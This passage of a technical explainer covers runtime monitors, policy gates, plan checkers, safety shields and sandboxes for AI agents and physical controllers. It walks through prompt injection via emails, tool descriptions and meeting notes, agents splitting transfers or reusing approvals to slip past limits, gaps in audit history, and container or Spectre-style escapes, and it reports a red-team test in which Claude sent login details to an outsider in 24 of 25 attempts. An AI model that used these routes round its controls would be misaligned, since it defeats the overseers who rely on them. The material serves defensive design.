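 any other action:               any other action:
 stay in "clean"                 stay in "read"
```

The gate starts in the state `clean`, where the agent may post any number of times. After the agent reads a customer file, the gate moves to `read`. If the agent then tries to post, the gate stops the run before the post takes effect. Computer scientists call this kind of diagram a *security automaton*.

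The rule is crude enough to block harmless actions. An agent that looks up an order in the morning can't announce the company's holiday opening hours in the afternoon, although the announcement has nothing to do with the customer. The rule can also miss leaks. The agent might save a copy of the file in an ordinary folder, where a second agent finds and posts it. If the second agent has its own gate, that gate is still in `clean` and allows the post. To prevent this, the gates have to share one history, or the software has to attach a label that stays with every copy of the data.

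### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a run and can do nothing except stop it. He proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules whose violation shows at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair it. If σ is a run and σ[1..i] is its first i actions, the condition is

σ breaks the rule ⟹ for some i, every run that starts with σ[1..i] breaks the rule

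Suppose a monitor stops every run that breaks the rule and never interrupts a run that obeys it. When the monitor stops a run, it has seen only the first i actions. It can't yet distinguish that run from any other that starts with the same i actions, so it would stop those too. Since it never interrupts a run that obeys the rule, all of these runs must break it.

The rule "Never post after reading a customer file" meets the condition, but "Every customer eventually gets a reply" doesn't, because a reply may still come however long a customer has waited. If the rule sets a 24-hour deadline, a violation happens at a definite moment. The monitor still can't enforce the rule, because stopping the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing without a reply.

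A monitor of this kind also can't enforce the rule "the contents of the file have no influence on what the agent posts". Whether the file influenced a post depends on what the agent would have posted if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The automaton above instead enforces a stricter rule that a monitor can check, so it also blocks the opening hours.

Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied monitors that can hold back actions or insert new ones. If every payment needs a receipt, such a monitor can hold the payment until the agent has issued the receipt, and then release both.

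The same limit appears in current products. Dogwood, a language for agent rules that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2026, covers what an agent must not do. According to InfoQ (2026), rules about what must eventually happen are still on its roadmap.

### Whether a right can leak

The automaton also relies on the company knowing which agents can read customer files. Which agents have access can change if agents can share files or create other agents.

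In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied systems that keep permissions in a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might access, and each cell lists rights such as "own" or "read". A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command first checks whether certain rights are present. It can then add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. For example:

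```
share(a, b, file):
    if a has "own" on file:
        give b "read" on file
```

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can determine, for every system and starting table, whether some sequence of commands can put a certain right into a cell that didn't have it. There is even a fixed set of commands for which no program can determine this for every starting table.

They showed that the table can imitate any computer program by using it to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each row stands for one square of the machine's tape. The rights in the table record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its internal state, and each command carries out one type of step. When the machine stops, a command adds the right in question, so anyone who could always predict whether that right leaks could solve the halting problem.

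The question becomes decidable under any of these restrictions:

- **No command creates rows or columns.** The table then has a finite number of possible contents, so a checker can in principle try them all. With 3 programs, 4 files and 2 rights, there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The number doubles with every further entry.
- **Each command makes only one change.** This rules out many ordinary commands. Creating a file and making its creator the owner, for example, takes two changes.
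- **Commands never remove anything, and each checks at most one condition.** Harrison and Ruzzo proved this in 1978. If commands may check two conditions, the question is undecidable again, even though nothing is ever removed.
- **The system uses only the commands of the take-grant model**, a small set of rules for passing rights along. A checker can then answer in time proportional to the size of the system.

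An agent with a fixed set of tools and no way to create accounts meets the first restriction. An agent that can start helpers and give them permissions may meet none of them. Its designers can still get an answer by limiting the number of helpers, which makes the table finite again.

### Limits that add up

Many rules over sequences concern totals. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $10,000 a day. A gate that checks only the size of each transfer would allow ten transfers of $2,000. If the gate also stores the day's total, it allows the first five and refuses the sixth.

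Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a gate on this principle in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. It translates each request into logical constraints, and a solver checks whether the state after the action would satisfy a fixed set of safety rules. If not, the gate refuses the action. An agent that starts in a safe state can therefore never reach an unsafe one, by the same kind of induction as in Moon and Varshney's theorem. The agent can't evade the rule by splitting a forbidden transfer into small ones, because the state includes the total transferred.

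Wu and colleagues assume that the AI model is hostile, knows all the rules and can plan many steps ahead. They also assume that it can act only through the gate and can't alter the gate, the solver or the rules. They exclude side channels.

The gate was tested in two scenarios. In the first, AI models tried to get around limits on financial transfers, for instance by splitting the payments. No attack succeeded, the gate refused no legitimate transfer, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In the second, an agent tried over 12 rounds to move data out of a simulated company network, and finally stated that it couldn't reach its goal. These results show that the method is fast and that the rules worked in two settings for which people had written them, but they give little indication of how hard it would be to write rules for an agent with hundreds of tools.

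The paper's theoretical case is weaker than its gate. Undecidability means that no general method can determine, for every system, whether it can reach a harmful state. A particular system may still be safe, so the undecidability of AI models' behaviour doesn't show, as Wu and colleagues argue, that a hostile model without such a gate can certainly reach a harmful state. The gate refuses an action because an ordinary check finds that it would break a rule, though the paper presents the refusal as a logical paradox that traps the agent.

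Running totals create a further problem when requests arrive at the same time. If two $6,000 transfers arrive together and the gate checks both before updating the total, it can approve both, and $12,000 leaves the account even if the limit is lower. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

An agent might similarly try to use one approval twice, or change the recipient after a person has approved a payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Mengting Wu, Yong Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same approval arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The paper says an approval doesn't establish that the user wanted the action, that the evidence for it was true, or that every action passes through the gate.

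### Checking the whole plan first

A monitor can stop an agent only after the run has begun, when the agent may already have read private data. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes having the AI model write its whole plan first and running it only if a checker accepts it.

His example is an email assistant with tools for fetching and sending mail. A user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one of the emails contains hidden instructions to send the summary to an outsider. An ordinary agent reads the email and may obey. In Meijer's design, the model writes this plan before it sees any email:

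```
emails  = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize(emails)
return summary
```

The malicious email arrives while the first line runs, when the plan is already fixed, so it can't add a step.

An attacker can still interfere earlier by hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it plans. The plan might then contain an extra line, `send_email(outsider, summary)`. The checker catches this with a rule that names a source, the result of `fetch_mail`, and a destination, the body of an email to any address outside the company. If any path through the plan carries data from the source to the destination, the checker rejects the plan.

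This rule is more precise than the automaton. If the user also wants to tell a client "I'm on holiday until Monday", the automaton would block that email because the agent has already read the inbox. The checker would accept it because the email's text doesn't come from the inbox.

A plan checker can also handle some rules that Schneider's monitors can't. If a plan has no loops, every path through it ends, so the checker can confirm that every path includes a reply to the customer. The reply will then go out as long as each tool finishes.

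Plans can also be wrong without any attacker. Meijer describes a model that has to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` and calls `delete_file("*.txt")`, which deletes every text file. If the specification requires only that the two files are gone, the plan satisfies it. The specification also needs a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool, stating that `delete_file` leaves every file that doesn't match its pattern unchanged. The task needs one as well, stating that all files except those two must remain. Otherwise a checker would still accept the plan.

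Meijer combines plan checks with monitoring because some facts are known only during the run. He also notes that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness, though he expects it to help.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues did measure it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. One LLM, which sees only the user's request, writes a program along these lines:

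```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = extract("document Bob asked for", notes)
doc     = read_file(name)
send_email(address, doc)
```

A second LLM carries out the `extract` steps. It reads untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return a value, so instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program.

An attacker who has edited the notes can still change the values. For example, they could replace `address` with their own, and the unchanged program would then send them the document. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. When the program combines values, the result inherits the restrictions on all of them. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. Here the policy might require that the recipient already has permission to read the document. The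 attacker doesn't, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user.

Labels on values alone would miss some leaks. Consider this program, in which `salary` comes from a confidential file:

```
if salary > 100000:
    post("yes")
else:
    post("no")
```

If a program posts "yes" or "no" depending on a salary in a file, the post reveals something about the salary even though neither word comes from the file. CaMeL's strict mode blocks this leak by giving everything inside a branch the label of the condition, but it also blocks more legitimate programs. An attacker may still learn something from how long a program runs or whether it stops with an error. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a malicious email from making its own summary false, because a false summary changes neither the program's steps nor where the data goes.

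CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Seven percentage points seems a small loss in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on an LLM recognizing attacks.

CaMeL did much worse in the workplace-messaging tests by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, where it completed fewer than a third of the tasks with its rules switched on. Messaging is probably hard for any such system, because much of the work is passing text from one person or website to another, which rules on data flow restrict. A fixed plan also fails when the next step depends on what a message says, as in "do whatever Anna asks for in her email".

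### Google's checker for CEL policies

A flawed rule gives poor protection even when software enforces it correctly. AI agents now write some of the rules that software enforces. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a checker, released in August 2026, for rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions such as "allow this request if the port is 80". The checker translates the rules into formulas, which it passes to the solver Z3.

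It can compare an old rule with a new one. In Google's example, the old rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production:

```
old:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
new:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

The new rule allows port 443 everywhere, although it looks like just a tidier version of the old one, because CEL evaluates `&&` ("and") before `||` ("or"). The checker reports a violation, with port 443 outside production as the failing case. Putting brackets around the two port conditions makes the rules equivalent. Unlike most agent actions, a rewritten rule has an earlier version to serve as its specification.

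The checker can also test whether a condition always holds. For example, if an engineer tests the assumption that every port number is either at most 80 or above 1024, the checker returns 81 as a counterexample.

Finally, users can state assumptions and a conclusion that must follow from them. Google's example is a policy that decides which programs may run on a company's servers. The assumptions are that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and the conclusion is that the policy refuses it. The checker finds that the policy lets privileged programs into production without approval.

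The example also shows why people have to read the formula as well as its name, since a solver proves or refutes only the formula. Google calls this requirement `universal_no_unapproved_privileged_prod`, which suggests it covers only privileged programs in production. But the formula has no condition on privilege or production, so it requires the policy to refuse every unapproved request from anyone who isn't an administrator, including a request to run a harmless program on a test server.

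A "verified" result covers every input to the rule as the checker models it. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the checker doesn't understand, the result is "inconclusive". Google does this to avoid false alarms, but anyone who relies on the checker for security should treat "inconclusive" as a failure. Results about nested lists also depend on how deeply the user sets the checker to examine them.

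A CEL rule checks one request at a time. To block a post after the agent has read a customer file, the rule would need the request to include a field such as `has_read_customer_data`. Other software would have to fill in that field correctly, and the proof doesn't cover that software.

### Strands Box

Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, keeps the history needed to enforce such a rule. It puts the agent in a sandbox and sends its actions through a policy engine. The engine's rules are written in Dogwood, which AWS says lets a rule refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes.

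Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes four checkpoints, for shell commands, Python code, external tools and network traffic. The engine refuses any action it checks unless a rule permits it. All four checkpoints write to one shared history, which serves as the state of the automaton from the start of this section. A company can therefore block web requests after the agent has read anything in a customer-data folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python program.

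Rules can also set limits, such as three Slack messages in ten minutes or $100 a day in payments. When the agent exceeds the Slack limit, it receives an error that names the rule, so it can wait and try again. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who worked on the design, gives another example of a rule, which lets an agent upload code only after the tests pass. Such a rule needs careful wording. If it requires only that the tests passed at some point, the agent can run them, change the code and upload the untested version.

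Users can accidentally create a gap in the history. They can use a settings file to give the agent direct access to certain files. The operating system controls that access, and the policy engine doesn't record it. If someone lists the customer-data folder in the settings file, the agent can read everything in that folder while the automaton stays in `clean`.

Strands Box enforces rules but doesn't prove that they achieve what the company wanted. Brooker also acknowledges that the trusted base is larger than in simpler sandboxes, because it includes two interpreters and the software that intercepts network traffic. A bug in any of them could let an agent bypass the rules. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. These measures provide weaker evidence than the proof Moon and Varshney obtained for their much smaller gate.

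### Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS launched as a preview on 1 December 2026, is meant to find mistakes in the rules before an agent runs. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, an LLM drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that Greenlight checks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action, such as reading and posting in the example above. Before approving a new rule, people can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Strands Box or an AWS gateway then checks each tool call against the approved rules.

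In *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), AWS vice president Shawn Bice explains the proof with the example of an airline agent that can cancel, refund or change tickets. The company adds the rule that the agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Greenlight then searches all possible combinations of actions for one that breaks the rule. Bice says the rule is proved if no such combination exists.

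The solver's result depends on the model of the airline. Suppose the rule lets the agent cancel a booking once it has found a free seat on another flight. Another customer could buy that seat after the agent cancels the old booking but before it reserves the new one. If the model includes other customers, the solver can find this sequence. If the model leaves them out, the solver finds no counterexample, and the proof is valid only for an airline with no other customers. The company could instead use a gate to require a confirmed new booking before any cancellation. But no gate can guarantee that every passenger eventually arrives, since a storm can cancel a flight regardless of what the agent does.

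Greenlight's proof holds only for the policies and the system that the organization has specified and modelled, as AWS's Bice says in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. AWS chief executive Matt Garman overstates the guarantee when he says, as quoted by ITWeb, that the logic rules out "any way an agent can break a specified rule". Someone also has to check that the LLM translated the company's written rules correctly, because the proof starts from the translation. Rules that Greenlight infers from an agent's past behaviour need particular care, since that behaviour may include mistakes nobody noticed.

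AWS's case for the product is based on how errors add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Greenlight can block mistakes that break a rule, but not others, such as rebooking a passenger on a permitted flight to the wrong city. Blocking an action may also leave the task unfinished. It is too early to say how much the service helps in practice, because early users such as Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics described plans rather than results at the launch.

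## Shields for controllers of physical systems

Software that blocks an unsafe action in a car or a chemical plant also has to supply a safe one, because the physical system keeps changing after the action is blocked. Refusing a software agent's request, by contrast, usually leaves files and accounts unchanged. A fixed list can't supply the safe action, because which actions are safe depends on the state of the machine.

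Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second, and its brakes cut its speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 100 metres from the edge, the controller may brake or carry on. At 40 metres it has to brake, and at 30 metres it can no longer stop the car in time.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a similar example to show why software has to plan ahead. They compute in advance which actions are safe in each state. Their *shield* sits between a learned controller and the machine, and either gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

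### Computing the safe states

The algorithm needs a model of the environment, which lists every state that could follow each state and action. It then works as follows:

1. Start with all states that don't break a safety rule.
2. Remove every state from which no action is sure to keep the system inside the set, whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If W₀ is the starting set, each round computes

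Wₙ₊₁ = all s in Wₙ with an action a such that every state that can follow s and a is in Wₙ

The set only shrinks, so the process ends if there are finitely many states. The shield permits an action only if every state that can follow is in the final set, W. If the system starts in W, it stays there by induction, and the shield always permits at least one action. The shield also blocks no more than it must, because from any state outside W the environment could force a violation whatever the controller did.

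### A ten-litre tank by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres, and users draw off 0 or 1. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres when the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never be empty or full, so in a 10-litre version the level must stay between 1 and 9 litres.

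A state consists of the level and the valve's condition, which gives 9 × 6 = 54 states at the start. The table shows which levels remain after each round.

| Valve | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, must stay open 2 more seconds | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–5 |
| Open, must stay open 1 more second | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Open, free to close | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Closed, must stay closed 2 more seconds | 1–9 | 2–9 | 3–9 |
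| Closed, must stay closed 1 more second | 1–9 | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| Closed, free to open | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |

Round 1 removes levels 8 and 9 for a valve that has to stay open, because the tank could gain 2 litres, and level 1 for a valve that has to stay closed, because the tank could lose 1 litre. In round 2, if the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, the tank can hold at most 5 litres now, because it must hold at most 7 after the first second. Likewise, if the valve has to stay closed for two more seconds, the tank must hold at least 3 litres now. Round 3 removes nothing, and 45 states remain.

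The shield's rules follow from the table. One second after the valve opens, the tank must hold no more than 5 litres, and it can gain 2 litres in that second. The shield therefore permits opening the valve only at 3 litres or less. It permits closing the valve only at 4 litres or more. A check that looked only one second ahead would permit opening at 7 litres, and the tank could overflow in the second after that.

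In the 100-litre tank, opening the valve for three seconds can add 6 litres. The level must not exceed 99 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. Below that limit, the controller has plenty of freedom to learn which levels cost least to heat, so nobody has to know this in advance.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without a shield, the program may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing.

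In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A simulated car learned to drive round a block. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shielded program never broke its two rules about when to surface, and it scored about the same as the unshielded one. For the water tank, both kinds of controller found the best strategy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The paper gives learning curves but no violation counts, so it doesn't show how many accidents the shields prevented.

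When a shield replaces an action, the training software can penalize the controller's original choice or give that choice the reward the replacement earned. In the second case, training doesn't discourage the controller from proposing unsafe actions. Even penalties don't guarantee that it will stop, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

### Larger and continuous systems

These early models were small, and the reported computing times were two seconds or less. Real speeds and positions vary continuously, so a physical system has infinitely many states. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides these states into small cells and runs the algorithm on them.

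In one of their examples, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. With 1,300 ranges of speed, 550 ranges of height and two modes of the ball, the model has 1,430,000 cells, and computing the shield took 218 seconds. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the tool could then merge them into 2,972 regions. A third variable with 1,000 ranges would raise the number of cells to 1.43 billion. Choosing better variables can greatly reduce the number of cells and the computing time. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells were enough, and the computation took five seconds.

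The tool estimates where each cell leads by simulating from sample points, so it can miss a rare outcome. None of 10,000 test runs with the ball broke the rule, which puts the failure rate below about 0.05% with 99% confidence. This is strong evidence, but weaker than the proof the algorithm gives for an exact model.

Engineers can also leave out variables that don't affect safety. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) shielded a player in a version of Pac-Man, where the danger is a ghost. Their safety model ignores which coins the player has collected but still has more than 100,000 states. Shields are harder to compute when some information is hidden, so *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into parts and computes their shields in parallel.

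### Simplex: one verified way out

For a machine with many variables, computing the whole safe set may be impossible. The Simplex design, from the 1990s, needs only one controller that is known to be safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts:

- An *advanced controller* does the work. It may be a neural network that nobody has verified.
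- A *baseline controller* is simple enough to verify, but usually performs worse.
- A *decision module* monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller when the system gets too close to danger.

Let R be the set of states from which the baseline controller keeps the system safe. The decision module lets the advanced controller act only if every possible next state is in R. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The car's baseline controller could brake as hard as possible. The small tank's baseline controller could open the valve at 3 litres or less and close it at 4 or more, whenever the valve is free to move. This rule works from all 45 safe states. For a more complicated machine, R is often smaller than W, so the decision module may interrupt the advanced controller earlier than a shield would.

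The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The software keeps predicting whether this manoeuvre would still clear the ground and starts it at the last moment. The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, it pulled a student pilot's aircraft out of a dive after he blacked out during a hard turn. The "advanced controller" in these cases was a human pilot who rarely flew near the limit, and a learned controller might trigger the backup far more often.

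Even the baseline controller can be unverified if the software checks its plans at runtime. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves such a design safe. In its case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

### How a larger inflow defeats the shield

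The trusted base of a shield includes the sensors and the model of the environment. Suppose the valve of the small tank wears out and lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2. The tank currently contains 3 litres, so the shield permits opening the valve. If nobody draws any water, the level rises to 6, 9 and then 12 litres, and the tank overflows. The level is outside the safe set after the first second, but the valve has to stay open for another two. The proof remains valid, because it covers only environments that fit the model.

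Modelling the larger inflow doesn't make this tank safe. Opening the valve could now add 9 litres in three seconds, and no starting level from 1 to 9 litres leaves room for that. If the valve never opens, the tank can run dry. The algorithm therefore removes every state, so the engineer at least learns in advance that no controller can guarantee safety. The 100-litre tank has enough room for the larger inflow, and its limit for opening the valve only falls from 93 to 90 litres.

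A faulty gauge can do the same damage. If it reads 3 litres when the tank holds 5, the shield permits opening and the level can reach 11. If the gauge is never wrong by more than 1 litre, the shield still works as long as it permits opening only at readings of 2 or less. If the error can be 2 litres, a reading of 3 could mean anything from 1 to 5, so opening the valve might overflow the tank and leaving it closed might empty it.

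In a car or a drone, a neural network that interprets camera images may take the place of the gauge. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to this kind of software. Someone must also write the model that the shield uses. This is feasible for a tank, but whether it is feasible for open-ended tasks is disputed.

### Probabilistic shields

A worst-case model treats a one-in-a-billion surge like an everyday event, so it may leave the controller with nothing to do. A *probabilistic shield* instead limits the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state to a chosen value p. It needs the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The lowest achievable risk β is 1 in an unsafe state, and in any other state it satisfies

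β(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′)·β(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall use β in a shield that starts the system with a risk budget of p. Before each action, the controller assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least its β, and the average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the current budget is 1%, and opening a valve leads with probability 10% to a state with a β of 5% and otherwise to one with a β of 0. The action needs a budget of 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, so the shield permits it. Because the average budget never rises and an unsafe state has a budget of 100%, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

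Probabilistic shields can't be as unobtrusive as the original kind. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A controller that picks the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that picks it in both always fails. When the robot is in the left room, the shield can't observe what the controller would have done in the right one, so to guarantee the limit it has to block some controllers that meet it.

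An older kind of probabilistic shield blocks actions that raise the risk too much at a single step, but doesn't guarantee a limit on the overall risk. In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, a power-management controller behind such a shield failed 47.9% of the time, although the limit was 1%. Their own shields guarantee the limit. Their largest model, of a drone delivering packages, has about 87,000 states. With a limit of 20%, one of the new shields permitted 73.3% of a reckless controller's actions, while a shield that allowed no risk permitted 16.0%.

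All these shields need the right probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to estimate a range for each probability, then plan for the worst values in it. If an action causes no overflow in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of the risk is 0, but a two-sided 95% range goes up to 3.6%. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates often missed the safety target when there were few samples. Shields built on ranges met the target but were more cautious, and with too few samples no shield could be built.

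Using ranges still requires a model. No number of samples can rule out an event that has never occurred, so the method needs either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each one. The samples also have to come from the system the shield will protect. If the tank's valve wears out after the engineers collect their data, the ranges will still describe the valve as it was before.

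## Sandboxes for code that cannot be verified

Unlike a shield, which needs a model of the machine it protects, a sandbox needs no model of the code inside it, because it only limits what the code can reach. Suppose an AI system writes a script that merges 2,000 sales spreadsheets with inconsistent column names. Engineers have no earlier program to compare it with and no formal definition of a correct merge. They can still use a sandbox to ensure that a faulty script can damage only copies of the spreadsheets and can't send them to anyone.

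### What a sandbox guarantees

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, state such limits as conditions on sets. They train AI agents to complete tasks by writing shell commands for Linux, and run every command in a sandbox. Let P be the running program together with every program it starts. The sandbox is meant to guarantee that

- writes(P) ⊆ W
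- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- time(P) ≤ T

W is the task's working folder, and R is a fixed set of system folders whose files the program may read and run but not change. The first two conditions mean the program writes only inside W and reads only inside W or R. The third means it contacts nothing over the network, and the fourth means it stops after at most T seconds. T was 10 in the experiments.

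For the spreadsheet script, W would contain the copies and R would contain Python and its libraries. Su and Wen enforce the file conditions with Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). If the script tries to open `/home/keys`, the kernel blocks it. The kernel checks when a program opens the file, so using `..` or starting another program to open it doesn't get around the restriction. For the network condition, Linux gives the program a separate network with no outside connections.

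These limits apply regardless of why the program does something. *How we contain Claude across products* describes how, in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a malicious prompt. The prompt included an instruction to send login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so Claude had little reason to suspect it. A sandbox that blocked access to either the file containing the login details or the outside address would have stopped all 24 successful attempts.

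The conditions don't cover what the script computes, so it can fill W with wrong totals or delete everything in it. Su and Wen therefore also reject commands that match certain patterns, including those for deleting whole folders and starting fork bombs (programs that keep starting copies of themselves until the computer stalls). A deletion that gets past this filter destroys only the contents of W. A fork bomb could do more harm, because none of the four conditions limits memory or the number of running programs. *Sandlock* (2026), which also builds on Landlock, adds limits on both. It won't start on versions of Linux that can't enforce all its rules, so users don't unknowingly get a weaker sandbox.

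### Checks inside the program

The guarantee depends on the mechanism that enforces the conditions. In 1993, Robert Wahbe and colleagues described *software fault isolation*, which puts the enforcement into the program itself. Before the program runs, a tool adds instructions that force every write into the program's own region of memory.

Suppose this region has 65,536 bytes and starts at address 1,048,576. The added instructions keep only the last 16 binary digits of each address and add 1,048,576. If the program tries to write to address 5,000,000, the write goes to 1,067,840, which is inside the region. The program can still corrupt its own data, but not data outside the region. The tool also has to restrict jumps, since the program could otherwise jump past the added instructions.

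WebAssembly, a program format that the major browsers have supported since 2017, builds this idea into the language. A WebAssembly program can refer only to positions in its own memory, and it can open a file or a network connection only by calling functions that the surrounding software provides. The trusted base includes those functions and the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. In 2021, developers fixed a bug that in rare cases made one such compiler, Cranelift, treat large positions as negative numbers. Position 2,147,483,648 became −2,147,483,648, which lies outside the program's memory.

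A verified compiler rules out such bugs. In 2022, Jay Bosamiya, Wen Shih Lim and Bryan Parno presented vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside its sandbox, whatever program it compiles. Unlike CompCert's proof, this one doesn't have to show that the output behaves as the source program specifies. Engineers can also leave the compiler unverified and check the machine code it produces. RockSalt, a 2012 checker for an older browser sandbox, was proved in Coq to accept only code that obeys the sandbox's rules.

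These proofs assume that the processor matches its formal description. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that even then a program can get data it has no right to read. To save time, processors start running the instructions that follow a check before the check has finished. If the check fails, they cancel the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, and the program can use these traces to work out the data.

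### Operating-system rules and virtual machines

Sandboxes for AI agents more often rely on the operating system. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a tool that uses Landlock on Linux and the similar Seatbelt on macOS. Once the tool has set the limits, the agent can't remove them for as long as the process runs. The trusted base is the entire kernel, which on Linux is tens of millions of lines of code. A bug in any part of the kernel that the sandboxed program can reach may let the program escape.

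A *container* gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the host computer's kernel. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To escape from a container, a program must break through the shared kernel's isolation, which has happened through kernel bugs, according to a University of Cambridge guide. To escape from a virtual machine, it must also get past isolation that the processor enforces. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel. The user must then trust the processor and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

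Anthropic chooses a sandbox to suit each product. Its chat service runs code in gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Claude Code runs code on the programmer's computer under restrictions enforced by the operating system. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who may not understand shell commands, runs code in a virtual machine. Security teams at some companies objected that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

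None of these layers limits what a program does with access it already has. If the spreadsheet script has the password to a customer database and is allowed to connect to it, a virtual machine won't stop it from deleting the customer records. Nono and Strands Box reduce this risk by giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. Software outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when the agent contacts an approved service. The agent can't copy the key, but it can still misuse the service while it has access.

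### seL4, a kernel with a proof

The seL4 kernel is small enough to prove correct. It has about 8,700 lines of C and leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds the right *capability*, a token that it can't forge. In 2009, Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues published a proof that the C code refines a formal specification of the kernel. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools and methods.

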